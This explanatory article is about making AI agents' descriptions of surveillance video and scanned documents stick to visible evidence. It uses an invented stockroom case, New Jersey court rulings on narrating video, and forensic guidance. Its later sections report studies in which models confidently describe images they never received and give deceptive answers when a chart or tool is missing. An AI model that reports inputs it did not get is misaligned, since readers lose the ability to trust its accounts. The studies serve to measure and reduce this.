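# Evidence-grounded reporting by AI agents: keeping conclusions to what a video or document shows

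## What it means to report only what the evidence shows

Evidence-grounded reporting means describing a recording or document so that a reader can trace every statement to something visible, audible or legible in it. The idea is much older than computing and applies to any clerk who copies out a ledger. It has become a technical subject because AI systems now describe camera footage, read scanned forms and draft reports from both. These systems are often right, but they also state things the source does not show, such as an action hidden behind someone's back, a digit under a smudge, or even the contents of an image that nobody supplied. These statements look just like the accurate ones around them, so a reader cannot identify them without checking the source.

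### How a model takes in a video or a page

These systems are built around a vision-language model, which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. The model receives only some of a video's frames, which software selects in a step called frame sampling. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common design for processing these frames. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns them into a grid of numerical features. A small network called the merger then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one token, the unit in which a language model handles its input. The language model receives these visual tokens along with the user's question and writes its answer.

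Still frames from a video don't show when each one occurs, so the software adds the time as text. Qwen3-VL receives a short label, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes labeling every frame individually and treating each as a separate image. When a model of this type reports that something happened at 04:13, the time comes from labels like these.

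The number of frames a model receives depends on the model and on whoever set up the software. Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives a default of one frame per second, so a ten-minute clip becomes 600 stills. Each frame takes 258 tokens, or 66 at low resolution, and each second of sound takes another 32. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) gives a default cap of 256 frames per video. For *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, researchers gave one model 32 evenly spaced frames per video, which would be one every 19 seconds in a ten-minute clip. They gave GPT-5 one labelled frame per second, tiled four to a picture for videos longer than 80 seconds, and gave Gemini the whole file. Two models "given the same video" may therefore have received different evidence. A model that gets only stills has no soundtrack, so any speech it reports must come from a transcript or captions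 in the picture, or be made up.

According to Anthropic's *PDF support* guide, Claude receives each page of a PDF as an image, along with the page's extracted text. If the page is a scan, any extracted text comes from an earlier program and includes any errors it made. The image can also lose detail. Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels and shrinks images that exceed a maximum, with a standard limit of 1,568 tokens. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 3,500 pixels tall and would need more than 11,000 tokens. The model therefore receives it at a height of roughly 1,300 pixels, where a pen stroke that was legible on the full scan may no longer be visible.

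All of this describes a single model call, in which someone else chooses the input and the model answers once. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly. At each step the model chooses an action, such as opening a file, loading a stretch of video or enlarging part of a page, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The model keeps notes along the way and writes a report at the end. Google built a version of this loop into Gemini in September 2026. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, explain that the model decides what to watch, at what speed, and whether to use frames, audio or transcript. They report that this uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens. The reduction comes from not loading most of a long video.

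That choice creates a risk, absent from a single call, that the agent will describe footage it never opened or write its final text from inaccurate notes. In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) divide a video agent's work into finding the relevant moment, watching it and reasoning about it. The median video in their test set ran for 26 minutes, and the median stretch containing the answer lasted ten seconds. An agent that looks at the wrong part of a video still has footage to describe. When they replaced the right frames with plausible ones from elsewhere in the same video, accuracy fell more clearly than when they only removed frames.

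### An invented case

In an invented example, a fixed camera in a stockroom records for ten minutes. At 04:05, four minutes and five seconds into the clip, a box is on a shelf. From 04:10 to 04:13, a person in a red jacket stands at the shelf with their back to the camera and their right hand hidden. The person blocks the camera's view of the shelf until 04:20, and when the shelf is visible again, the box is no longer on it. The clip comes with a scanned delivery note. The quantity on the note has three digits, but a smudge covers the middle one, so it reads "1?0".

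Somebody asks an agent what happened to the box. It could answer:

> The man stole the box at 04:13.

Or it could answer:

> At 04:05 a box is on the shelf. From 04:10 to 04:13 a person in a red jacket stands at the shelf with their back to the camera and their right hand out of view. The person blocks the view of the shelf until 04:20. At 04:20 the box is no longer there, but the clip does not show it leaving the shelf.

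The short answer most people would give may be right, but explaining its flaws requires a few definitions.

### Claims, observations and inferences

A claim is one statement in a report that a reader can check on its own against a source. Sentences are a poor unit for checking because they depend on the sentences around them and often contain several claims. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) starts from the standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because nobody can tell who "he" is, but "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" does. In the stockroom example, "he took it then" would have to name the person, the object and the time before anyone could check it.

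"The man stole the box at 04:13" contains at least four claims: that the person is a man, that he took the box, that he took it at 04:13, and that he had no right to it.

An observation is a claim that a viewer can confirm from the source alone, at a stated time or place in it, such as "At 04:05 a box is on the shelf." An inference needs something beyond the source, such as intent, identity, cause or an unseen action. All four claims in the short answer are inferences, but some are much better supported than others. It is reasonable to infer that the person removed the box, because it was there before the person stood in front of it and gone afterwards. Still, the box might have slipped off the back of the shelf, or someone else might have reached it from the far side, and the clip doesn't rule out either. The claim that it happened at 04:13 is weaker, because that is only when the hand came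 back into view, and the shelf stayed out of sight for another seven seconds. Whether the person "stole" the box depends on who owned it and what the person had permission to do, which no camera angle would settle. Police and forensic examiners have their own rules about how far a description may go.

A report can include inferences. "The person in the red jacket may have taken the box, since nobody else is visible near the shelf" is useful to an investigator, who can see what it rests on. The problem starts when a report words an inference as an observation, for example by stating that the person took the box and giving the time to the second. This is a hallucinated observation, a claim presented as seen or read that the source does not show. The same belief about the box can be a fair inference or a hallucinated observation, depending on how the report presents it.

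A claim is grounded when its source supports it. Rashkin and colleagues give an easy test for this. A claim *s* passes if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the part of the source offered in support. The reader may do some light reasoning. For example, a paragraph that gives a person's date of birth and an album's release date supports a claim about the person's age when the album came out, even though it never states the age. Rashkin and colleagues tried the test on conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables, and trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement. They didn't study footage, but the test extends to it fairly easily if *P* is a stretch of the clip and the reader is a viewer. "According to the clip at 04:13, the man stole the box" fails, while "According to the clip from 04:05 to 04:20, the box was gone within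 fifteen seconds of the earlier view" passes, because the viewer only has to subtract one timestamp from the other.

### Grounded and true

A grounded claim can be false. Suppose the supplier typed the wrong quantity on the delivery note and only forty items arrived. An agent that reports a three-digit quantity beginning with 1 has described the note accurately, even though the note is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test; they treat the source as the reference and leave its quality to separate checks. The wording of a report therefore matters. "The note gives the quantity as 1?0, with the middle digit smudged" is correct however many items arrived, while "At least a hundred items arrived" repeats the supplier's mistake as fact.

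A claim can also be true but ungrounded. Suppose the agent writes 120 and a clean copy of the note later shows that 120 is correct. The agent's claim was still ungrounded, because the middle digit was illegible on the scan and could have been any digit. The agent would have reported 120 just as confidently if the clean copy had shown 150.

Lucky answers of this sort appear to be common. Gong and colleagues examined three video agents and found that 42 to 65 per cent of their correct answers lacked sufficient support in the video. The true share could well be lower, because an automatic checker judged the answers from sampled frames and may have missed support in frames it never received. On a second collection of longer answers, the checker also flagged almost everything, whatever the agent had been shown. Even if the share were much lower, the number of correct answers would be a poor measure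 of whether an agent had looked at the video.

### Contradicting a source and adding to it

An unsupported claim can contradict the evidence or add to it. If a report says "The person wore a blue jacket" and the clip shows another color, anyone can refute the claim by pointing to a frame. "The person slid the box under the jacket" adds to the clip if the camera had no view of the front of the person's body, and no frame can refute it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for text summaries. It calls a hallucination intrinsic when it misrepresents material in the source and extrinsic when it brings in material that the source does not contain. In an intrinsic example, a summary of a news article about the race for London mayor misrepresented names and terms from the article by calling Sadiq Khan a "former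 London mayor". In an extrinsic one, a summary gave the year of the election as 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the article.

Someone who checks only whether a report conflicts with the footage will accept unsupported additions such as "the man stole the box at 04:13", because nothing in the clip contradicts them. Some definitions have the same problem. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines video hallucination as plausible text that contradicts the observable evidence, which, read strictly, excludes unsupported additions. The paper's classification is broader and more useful. It separates distortion, where the model misdescribes visible evidence, from fabrication, where no clear visual evidence exists and the claim comes from elsewhere. For example, the output "the person is standing up" is distortion if the video shows the person sitting down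 and the model has reversed the movement, but fabrication if no such movement is visible at all.

Much fabrication comes from a model's language prior, its expectation, learned from text, of what usually appears or happens, which can override the visual input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, cut videos of dives short and asked models whether the clip showed the diver entering the water. When the clip kept only the first tenth of the dive, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was right about 80 per cent of the time. When it kept 70 per cent, still without the water entry, the model was right less than 1 per cent of the time. The model was more likely to report the missing ending when it saw more of the familiar sequence, though results from a small open model are weak evidence about the largest ones. A model shown a person at a shelf and then an empty shelf might similarly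 report that the person took the item, even if the video doesn't show it.

A report on evidence can include outside knowledge if it is stated as a separate claim with its own source. The person who reads a report on the stockroom clip is usually reading it instead of watching the clip, and cannot otherwise tell which details came from the camera. For summaries, Maynez and colleagues argue that background knowledge is acceptable if the result is factual and better for it, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that such additions could improve a summary. That is sensible for news, where adding the year of an election helps the reader. But in Maynez and colleagues' early study, more than 90 per cent of the additions (extrinsic hallucinations) were false, though the systems involved are long obsolete. VideoHallucer, a 2024 test for video models,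 measures true additions as well as false ones. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) describes it as having one category for extrinsic hallucinations that are factual and another for those that are not.

### Invented content and useless caution

An agent can avoid hallucinated observations by reporting nothing, but it then leaves out what the evidence does show. For example, answering "the footage is unclear and no conclusion is possible" about the stockroom omits the red jacket, the times, the blocked view and the missing box, all of which are plainly visible. Putting "appears to" in front of every verb also loses information, though less obviously, because the box on the shelf at 04:05 then sounds as doubtful as the hand that nobody could see. On the delivery note, reporting the whole quantity as illegible would discard two legible digits.

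A method for keeping agents to the evidence has to limit both invented content and useless caution, and a measure of one means little without the other. ARGUS, a test in which models describe 500 videos, scores hallucination and omission separately. Gong and colleagues ran five open systems on it. The average score was 56 for hallucination and 83 for omission, where lower is better, and every system did worse on omission. Leaving out a detail without saying so differs from declining to answer, which later work scores separately, but the result shows that a system can invent a lot and still miss most of what a video shows.

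How to weigh the risk of overstating the evidence against the risk of being too cautious depends on who will act on the report. If a manager will use it to accuse an employee, the word "stole" could lead to an innocent person losing their job, while an overcautious report means the manager spends ten minutes watching the clip. If the agent is sorting through thousands of hours of footage that nobody will ever watch, people may never learn of an event it declines to describe.

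## Where observation ends and inference begins

Anyone who wants an AI agent to keep to the evidence has to tell it where description stops and inference begins. Courts have had to settle the same question for police officers who describe surveillance footage to juries. The New Jersey Supreme Court did so in two decisions on August 2, 2023. In both, a detective who had not seen the crime narrated a recording of it, much as an AI agent describes a clip.

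### What two detectives said over the video

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Watson* (2023) concerned a 57-second bank robbery, all of it caught on camera. Sergeant Frank Vitelli, the lead detective, had watched the video many times and talked the jury through it in answer to questions such as "What do you see?" He said that the robber took off a glove, held a note on the counter with two fingers and pushed the outer door open with his left elbow. He also said that "the suspect was very careful" and was trying not to leave evidence behind.

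The court accepted that someone who has studied a recording can help a jury by narrating it, but it set four limits. Narrators must answer focused questions instead of giving a running commentary. They can describe what appears on the recording but not offer opinions about it. They must avoid facts that the parties reasonably dispute, and they can't draw inferences, even from other evidence. A narrator may say that the man opened the door with his elbow, if nobody reasonably disputes it, but not that he did so to avoid leaving fingerprints. In another of the court's examples, an investigator could say that a bartender served a bearded customer at 11:15, 11:45 and 12:20, but not that the customer had been drinking heavily.

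The judges also disliked some of Vitelli's hedging. He had said "it appears the suspect removes the glove" and "it looks like he's using his elbow", which made him sound as if he were giving an opinion. The court acknowledged that this might only have been his style. When an agent writes "appears to", a reader likewise can't tell whether the picture was blurred, the agent was guessing, or the agent always writes that way.

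The court reversed Watson's conviction because of a flawed courtroom identification, so its comments on Vitelli's narration are guidance for a retrial. It also asked for an instruction telling jurors that they, not the narrator, decide what a video shows. New Jersey Courts (2025) added a model instruction on narration two years later.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Dante C. Allen* (2023) applied these limits to a shooting. Police officer Terrence McGhee chased Allen into a vacant lot, and Allen's handgun went off. McGhee testified that Allen turned and fired at him, but Allen testified that the gun went off by accident as he was trying to throw it onto a roof. The attempted murder charge depended on which account the jury believed.

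Detective Michael Campanella, who arrived after the shooting, showed the jury two silent surveillance videos and explained how he had used them to search the lot. Pointing to a "white blip", he said, "That's the defendant firing the handgun." He said another moment showed the suspect "turning towards the officer", then added that the officer was off camera from that angle.

The court found nothing wrong with Campanella saying that he used the flashes to decide where to look for shell casings. He could also have said that the video showed a weapon discharging at a particular location. But he could not say that Allen had turned toward the officer and fired, because the parties sharply disputed what Allen did and Campanella knew about it only from the recording. The court also rejected his statement that the suspect had "discharged the first round", because it too described an act by Allen.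 An agent never has the firsthand knowledge that allowed McGhee, who was there, to describe the shooting.

All seven members of the court agreed that these remarks were improper but split four to three on whether the remarks mattered. The majority upheld the conviction, citing Allen's own admissions and a ballistics expert who testified that the gun had not gone off by accident. The dissenters replied that the footage was dark and grainy and that the detective had given his opinion on the only question in dispute.

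### The case for letting a narrator say more

The Attorney General of New Jersey's *Amicus Brief* (2023), filed in *Watson*, argued that narration by an officer who has reviewed footage repeatedly helps jurors and leaves their role intact. Several courts outside New Jersey have taken a similar view, and the New Jersey Supreme Court reviewed their reasoning. In one federal case, an officer had watched a recording of a demonstration more than 100 times. The recording showed over 200 people, and the appeals court thought jurors would probably miss details with so much happening at once. In a California case, a detective had watched a video at least 50 times and kept noticing things she had missed. The court said narration only has to be helpful, even if jurors could have found the same details themselves.

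The court in *Watson* accepted much of this. The robber used his elbow for a split second, and the court thought it right to point this out to jurors. The disagreement is about whether the person who points out a detail may also say what to conclude from it. In another federal case, an officer who had watched each video about fifty times pointed to passengers' clothing to show that someone in one video also appeared in a later one. Under *Watson*, a narrator could point out a distinctive shirt in both videos but couldn't say the wearer was the same person if the other side reasonably disputed that.

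Neither side has measured how narration affects what jurors see. *Watson* cites psychological studies on eyewitness identification, but on narration it relies on the rules of evidence and earlier cases. Courts elsewhere don't all follow New Jersey's rule, and some bar narration by anyone who wasn't present at the event. The Visual Evidence Lab's *Video's Day in Court*, a 2025 report from legal and technical experts, found that US courts lack clear and consistent guidelines on video evidence.

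The argument from repeated viewing is a good reason to let an agent replay, slow down and enlarge a recording. In a later case, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that playing a hard-to-see video in slow motion did not alter or distort it. The argument also supports having the agent give exact times, so that a reader can look at the same frames. It is a weaker reason to let the agent draw conclusions, because replaying a video doesn't reveal what a hidden hand was doing.

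Two of the court's limits need adjusting for written reports. A continuous description is useful in an agent's report because the reader, unlike a juror, often doesn't have the video in front of them. A report can also include the kind of inferences the court reserves for closing argument, kept in a separate part.

### How forensic examiners and police divide the work

Forensic laboratories distinguish between kinds of tasks as well as kinds of statements. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for US laboratories, describes three kinds of tasks in version 1.1 of its *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis* (March 2024). Technical preparation includes making working copies, checking that files are intact and getting them to play properly. Examination means extracting technical information, for example by reading metadata, putting recordings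 in chronological order or reducing noise in the picture. Interpretation means using expertise to form opinions about a recording or its content. SWGDE listed version 2.0 in August 2025, but its current list dates that version December 10, 2025.

An agent does all three kinds of work, often without separating them. Choosing frames and enlarging part of one are preparation and examination, and a mistake there affects every sentence that follows. SWGDE tells analysts to document each processing step and its settings so that someone else can reproduce the result. An agent can do the same by logging which frames it opened and what it did to them.

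Under the three categories, an opinion about what is in the picture already counts as interpretation, so they can't be used to tell which descriptions are safe. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Content Analysis* (2024) is more helpful. Examiners look for anything that hinders an opinion, such as an obstruction, a distant camera or compression, and record the features they can see. They then weigh those features and form an opinion, which may be "inconclusive". In a worked example about a getaway car, the examiner records the shape of the grille and the position of the license plate, and notes that the plate and the logo are too unclear to read. The examiner concludes that the car is "most consistent with" a certain make and model over a range of years. A comparably trained colleague then reviews the work.

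SWGDE also advises laboratories to limit information that the examiner doesn't need, because it can bias the result. "Who stole the box?" is therefore a poor question to give an agent, because it presupposes a theft. A better one is "What happens at the shelf between 04:00 and 04:25?"

Identification has stricter rules. The UK Government's *Image Comparison and Interpretation Guidance Issue 2* separates technical processes from subjective interpretation and associates expert interpretation with comparing faces, clothing, gait and vehicles. Under the Minneapolis Police Department's *Statements Regarding Surveillance Video Identifications and Comparisons* (2026), only a qualified forensic video analyst may make comparisons from video or testify to them. Case reports can't state that anyone else has identified a person from surveillance footage, even provisionally. Officers may still write that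 someone's clothing "appeared similar" and look for and stop a person who fits that description. The restriction on reports matters more now that some police departments use AI to draft them.

"Appeared similar" can be a statement about features, though it may look like the hedging that the New Jersey court criticized. The writer makes it one by naming the features, as in "both jackets are red with a white stripe on the left sleeve," so that a reader can check them.

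### A graded scale

Together, these rules suggest a scale of six kinds of statement, ordered roughly by how much a reader must add to what the recording shows. None of these institutions uses the scale in this form.

| Kind of statement | Example from the stockroom | What would support it | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | The person wears a red jacket. | A frame in which the feature is clear | Observation |
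| Movement | The right hand comes back into view at 04:13. | Frames from before and after | Observation |
| Named action | The person takes the box off the shelf. | A view of the hand, the box and the contact between them | Observation if all of this is in view, otherwise inference |
| Identity | The person is the night supervisor. | Knowledge of what the supervisor looks like, or another record | Inference |
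| Intent | The person meant to keep the box. | Evidence about the person's plans or later conduct | Inference |
| Cause | The box is gone because the person removed it. | A view of the removal, or reasons to exclude other explanations | Inference; report the order of events as an observation |

The statements in the table are not ordered by probability. The one about cause is at the bottom, but it is much more likely to be true than the one about intent.

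Campanella's sentence about the "white blip" shows how quickly a description can move down the table. A patch of white light is a visible feature. "Firing the handgun" is a named action, and neither he nor the jury could see a finger on a trigger. "The defendant" is an identity, which was harmless here only because Allen admitted he was the man in the video. "Firing" also suggests intent, which was the question the jury had to decide.

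Even visible features can be uncertain. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J. Caneiro* (2025), a murder and arson prosecution in the Superior Court of New Jersey, a trial judge applied *Watson* to night footage from several houses. The judge let a detective point out lighter and darker areas on a vehicle and call it "light-colored", but did not let the detective name a specific color. An agent working from dark footage should be equally careful about naming the color of a jacket.

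### Hard cases

Some verbs include a conclusion. "Stole" implies that the person who took something didn't have permission, and "fled" implies that the person who ran out through the rear door wanted to escape. A writer can test a verb by replacing it with the plainest description of the movement. Any meaning lost in the replacement needs its own evidence.

Nouns can also carry inferences. In *Watson*, Vitelli agreed that the note was "a barrier" between the robber's fingertips and the counter, and the New Jersey Supreme Court considered that an opinion. A viewer could see where the note was, but calling it a barrier gave it a purpose. The court had earlier barred an officer from telling jurors that an object in a video appeared to be a gun, because they could judge the video for themselves. "Suspect", "victim" and "weapon" have the same problem in an agent's report.

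"Reached toward" and "reached into" need different evidence. "Reached into the bag" means that the hand passed the bag's opening, so both must be visible. "Reached toward the bag" means only that the hand moved in the bag's direction, but a single camera flattens depth, and a hand that overlaps a bag in the picture may be a meter in front of it. The bag also has to be in the frame. When Campanella said "turning towards the officer", the officer was out of shot, so that view alone could not confirm the direction. In *Caneiro*, the judge let a witness say when a silhouette behind a frosted garage door entered and left the frame, but not that it moved toward or away from any particular landmark outside. In the stockroom, the right hand is hidden from 04:10 to 04:13, so the footage doesn't support either phrase for that hand during those seconds.

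A negative claim such as "nobody entered" covers every moment of a period and every way in. Video can support it only if the camera had the whole entrance in view throughout, with nothing in the way and a picture clear enough to show a person, and the agent received enough of the recording. If the agent gets only 32 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute clip, someone who crosses a doorway in two seconds has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any of them. At one frame per second, that person would appear at least once. The agent can report "No person is visible in the doorway in frames taken every second from 04:00 to 04:25" as an observation, but "nobody entered" is an inference unless the doorway is the only way in.

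Following a person from one camera to another raises the question of identity even when nobody is named. The Superior Court of New Jersey let a detective say that two cameras showed the same vehicle if their views overlapped or adjoined, and the defense accepted this. He couldn't say so if the cameras were far apart or the recordings were far apart in time. This applied even to a single camera that recorded a vehicle shortly after 2 a.m. and the same or a different vehicle two hours later. He could point out features visible in both clips. The judge also required proof before anyone told the jury that one camera's clock was three minutes off. An agent that builds a timeline from several cameras needs to check their clocks too.

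Suppose a stockroom camera shows a person in a red jacket, and a corridor camera later shows a person in a red jacket at 04:40. The agent can report both sightings and add that the two views don't overlap and that the jacket is the only feature the figures visibly share. Writing "The person then walks down the corridor" would be an inference, because it assumes both cameras show the same person.

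When a sound has no visible source, identifying it is an inference. The judge in *Caneiro* let a witness point out faint noises on the garage recording but not interpret or identify them. Jurors can hear the recording, but someone reading a written report needs a description, such as "a single short, low sound at 04:16, source not visible". "The box hits the floor at 04:16" would be an inference. Speech can be quoted if the words are clear, but saying who spoke is an inference when no speaker is in view.

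### The objection that every description interprets

A skeptic can object that even the top row of the table involves interpretation. Calling a brown shape a box means classifying it based on experience of other boxes. The court's own example of a factual statement, that a man opened a door with his elbow, includes a claim about what made the door move. On this view, observations are just interpretations that people no longer notice they are making.

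The two cases give the objection some support. In *Allen*, the trial judge admitted Campanella's narration, the first appeals court would have excluded all of it, and the Supreme Court allowed most of it and rejected the rest. In *Watson*, the first appeals court upheld narration that the Supreme Court went on to criticize. Experienced judges disagreed about the same testimony in each case, so the line is not obvious.

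But a reporting rule can work even if no description is free of interpretation. It can count as observation whatever competent viewers would agree on from the source alone. Everyone who watches the stockroom clip will call the object a box, and the word won't mislead readers. *Watson* uses a similar test when it keeps narrators away from facts that are "reasonably disputed". "Reasonably" is there to stop a party from disputing everything in a recording in bad faith.

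The court's version depends on what the parties dispute, which an agent usually doesn't know. The court could treat "a weapon discharged here" as a neutral statement because both sides accepted that Allen's gun had gone off, but someone with only the silent video would have seen a flash. A better test for an agent is to imagine several viewers who can replay and enlarge the clip but know nothing else about the case. A statement counts as an observation if they would all confirm it and could point to where they saw or heard it.

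Pointing to the evidence is essential because people also agree on likely stories. Most viewers would say the person in the red jacket took the box, but none of them could find a frame that shows it.

This test has weaknesses. Viewers can share a mistake, for instance about depth, and "competent" means something different for an X-ray than for a stockroom. Assembling a panel for every sentence is also impractical, so the writer has to imagine the viewers and check a sample of reports with real ones. Where the answer is unclear, the agent can use the plainer description. "The right hand is out of view" takes no longer to write than "the person grabs something", and it is still correct if the person grabbed nothing.

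### A short standard for the stockroom

An operator could put a standard like this one in the agent's prompt, with separate marks for illegible text in documents:

1. State what is visible or audible, and when, in words that competent viewers would confirm from the clip alone.
2. Name an action only if everyone and everything it involves is in view. Otherwise describe the movement.
3. Refer to people by visible features. Call two sightings the same person only if the view is continuous or the cameras' views overlap or adjoin.
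4. Say what blocked or limited the view, and for how long.
5. For anything absent, write "not visible" and give the area and period checked.
6. Describe a sound without naming its source, unless the source is in view.
7. Use "appears" only with a reason, such as blur or distance.
8. Put identity, intent, cause and unseen actions in a separate part, with the observations behind them and any other explanation the clip leaves open.

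Under this standard, the agent's answer about the box would read:

> The clip shows a box on the shelf at 04:05. From 04:10 to 04:13, a person in a red jacket stands at the shelf with their back to the camera and their right hand out of view. The person blocks the view of the shelf until 04:20, when it is visible again without the box. No one else is visible near the shelf from 04:05 to 04:20, but its far side is out of view. The inference is that the person may have removed the box, because it was on the shelf before they blocked the view and gone afterwards. It could also have fallen behind the shelf, or someone could have taken it from the far side. The clip does not show who the person is or whether they had permission to take the box.

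## Making sure the agent received and looked at the evidence

Careful wording doesn't help if the agent never received the video. An upload can fail, a program can drop an attachment between two steps, and a video tool can return black frames. When this happens, vision-language models often answer anyway instead of reporting the problem.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models describe images they never received. The Stanford team assembled Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, license plates and satellite views. They sent the questions without any pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.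 On average, the models produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked about the same tissue slide, which neither model had received, GPT-5 identified it as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

Telling models to rely on the evidence made mirages more common. When the researchers told models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. This instruction, which is common in evaluation prompts, implies that there is an image. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply, even in consumer chat products, where models otherwise noticed a missing image more often. Software that adds such a line automatically should first confirm that the attachment exists.

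In medical cases, the invented findings leaned toward disease. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. The test covered only one model, and asking for a diagnosis may itself suggest illness. A model asked to review security footage might also lean toward crime, but the researchers didn't test that.

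Correct answers don't rule out a mirage. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests, two of them about video, with and without the images. They define a mirage score as

*accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.*

Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 44 per cent correctly (456 questions) without images and 61.5 per cent with them, so it kept 71 per cent of its accuracy. Part of that is luck, because each question has five options and random guessing would give about 33 per cent on the same measure. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images. But they trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, and it beat both the leading models and radiologists on held-out questions by using cues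 in the wording.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests the researchers tried when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was removed without comment. The researchers suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image exists, although they didn't examine its internals. A tester who wants to know what happens after a failed upload should therefore remove the image without telling the model.

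### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of this kind, using questions about charts with all the charts removed. The older o3 model gave deceptive answers 87 per cent of the time, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. GPT-5's result is much better than the rates on Phantom-0, which included GPT-5 among the models tested. This may be because the chart test closely resembles GPT-5's training, though the questions and grading also differed.

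The improvement didn't last. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, GPT-5.1 failed about 34 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 failed 89 per cent of the time when the prompt set a strict output format and 54 per cent when it didn't. OpenAI explains that an instruction such as "Only output an integer" leaves no room to report a missing image, and GPT-5.2 put the instruction first. Any form that an agent fills in should therefore accept "no image received" as an answer. That would not prevent every failure, since GPT-5.2 still failed more than half the time without a strict format.

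The baseline evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimate deception from representative user conversations instead of repeating the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related test, in which a task needs an unavailable search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Newer models can do better, but the reversal between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 is a good reason to rerun a missing-input test after every model change.

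### What falls between the frames

An agent can receive the right clip and still miss the frames that matter. Suppose the software takes evenly spaced frames with a gap of *g* seconds, and an event lasting *d* seconds starts at a random moment. The chance that at least one frame lands on the event is *d/g*, or 100 per cent if the event lasts at least as long as the gap. For a ten-minute clip, and at Google's default of 258 tokens per frame, this gives:

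| Frames | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a 3-second event | Chance of catching a half-second event | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18.8 seconds | 16% | 3% | 8,000 |
| 128 | 4.7 seconds | 64% | 11% | 33,000 |
| 256 | 2.3 seconds | 100% | 21% | 66,000 |
| 600 (one per second) | 1 second | 100% | 50% | 155,000 |

In the stockroom clip, an arbitrary choice of sampling times can determine whether the agent sees that the person's right hand is hidden. With 128 frames starting at 00:00, the agent receives one frame at 04:08.4 and the next at 04:13.1. The hand is hidden for three seconds between them, so the agent could report that the hand was in view in every frame it received. If the software took each frame from the middle of its interval instead, the agent would receive a frame at 04:10.8, when the hand is out of view.

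One frame is also not enough to identify most actions. A still of a hand on a box doesn't show whether the person is picking it up or putting it down. At one frame per second, a three-second movement appears in about three frames, which is usually enough to show its direction. A half-second movement appears in one frame at most.

For the same reason, "not seen in the sampled frames" is a much weaker statement than "did not happen". Suppose an investigator initially gives a three-second event a 50 per cent chance of having happened. If 128 frames show no sign of it, that chance falls only to about 26 per cent. For a half-second event it falls to 47 per cent, barely below the initial 50 per cent. Both figures assume that any frame landing on the event would show it clearly.

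The agent can fix this by sampling a short stretch again at a higher rate. Four frames per second from 04:00 to 04:25 makes 100 frames and uses about 26,000 tokens, while the same rate for the whole clip would use about 620,000. Within those 25 seconds, a half-second movement appears in two frames, and the agent can time it to within a quarter of a second. Resampling can't add frames that the camera didn't record.

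The agent also needs a reason to look at that stretch. In the stockroom it has one, because the box is missing afterwards. Someone who touched the shelf for half a second and changed nothing would leave no such clue in a sparse first pass. One compromise is a first pass at one frame per second in low resolution. At 66 tokens per frame, this uses about 40,000 tokens, only slightly more than 128 frames at the default resolution, but it may miss small details.

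### When the picture is bad for a while

Frames can also arrive blurred or noisy, and a model that misreads one can repeat the error on later, clear frames. *DIQ-H* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with more than 500 image sequences, adding motion blur, sensor noise and compression damage to some of the frames and asking questions as each sequence goes on. In many sequences the early frames are damaged and the later ones are clean, to test whether a model corrects itself. In the paper's illustration, a model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in one bad frame and keeps reporting a blue truck after the picture clears.

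They tested 16 models and measured a recovery rate, the share of early mistakes that a model had corrected by its final answer. GPT-4o did best, correcting 78.5 per cent, while Phi-3-Vision, a small open model, corrected 38.9 per cent. Damage also caused more errors in the first place. The hallucination rate of LLaVA-7B, another small model, rose from 16.9 to 27.5 per cent.

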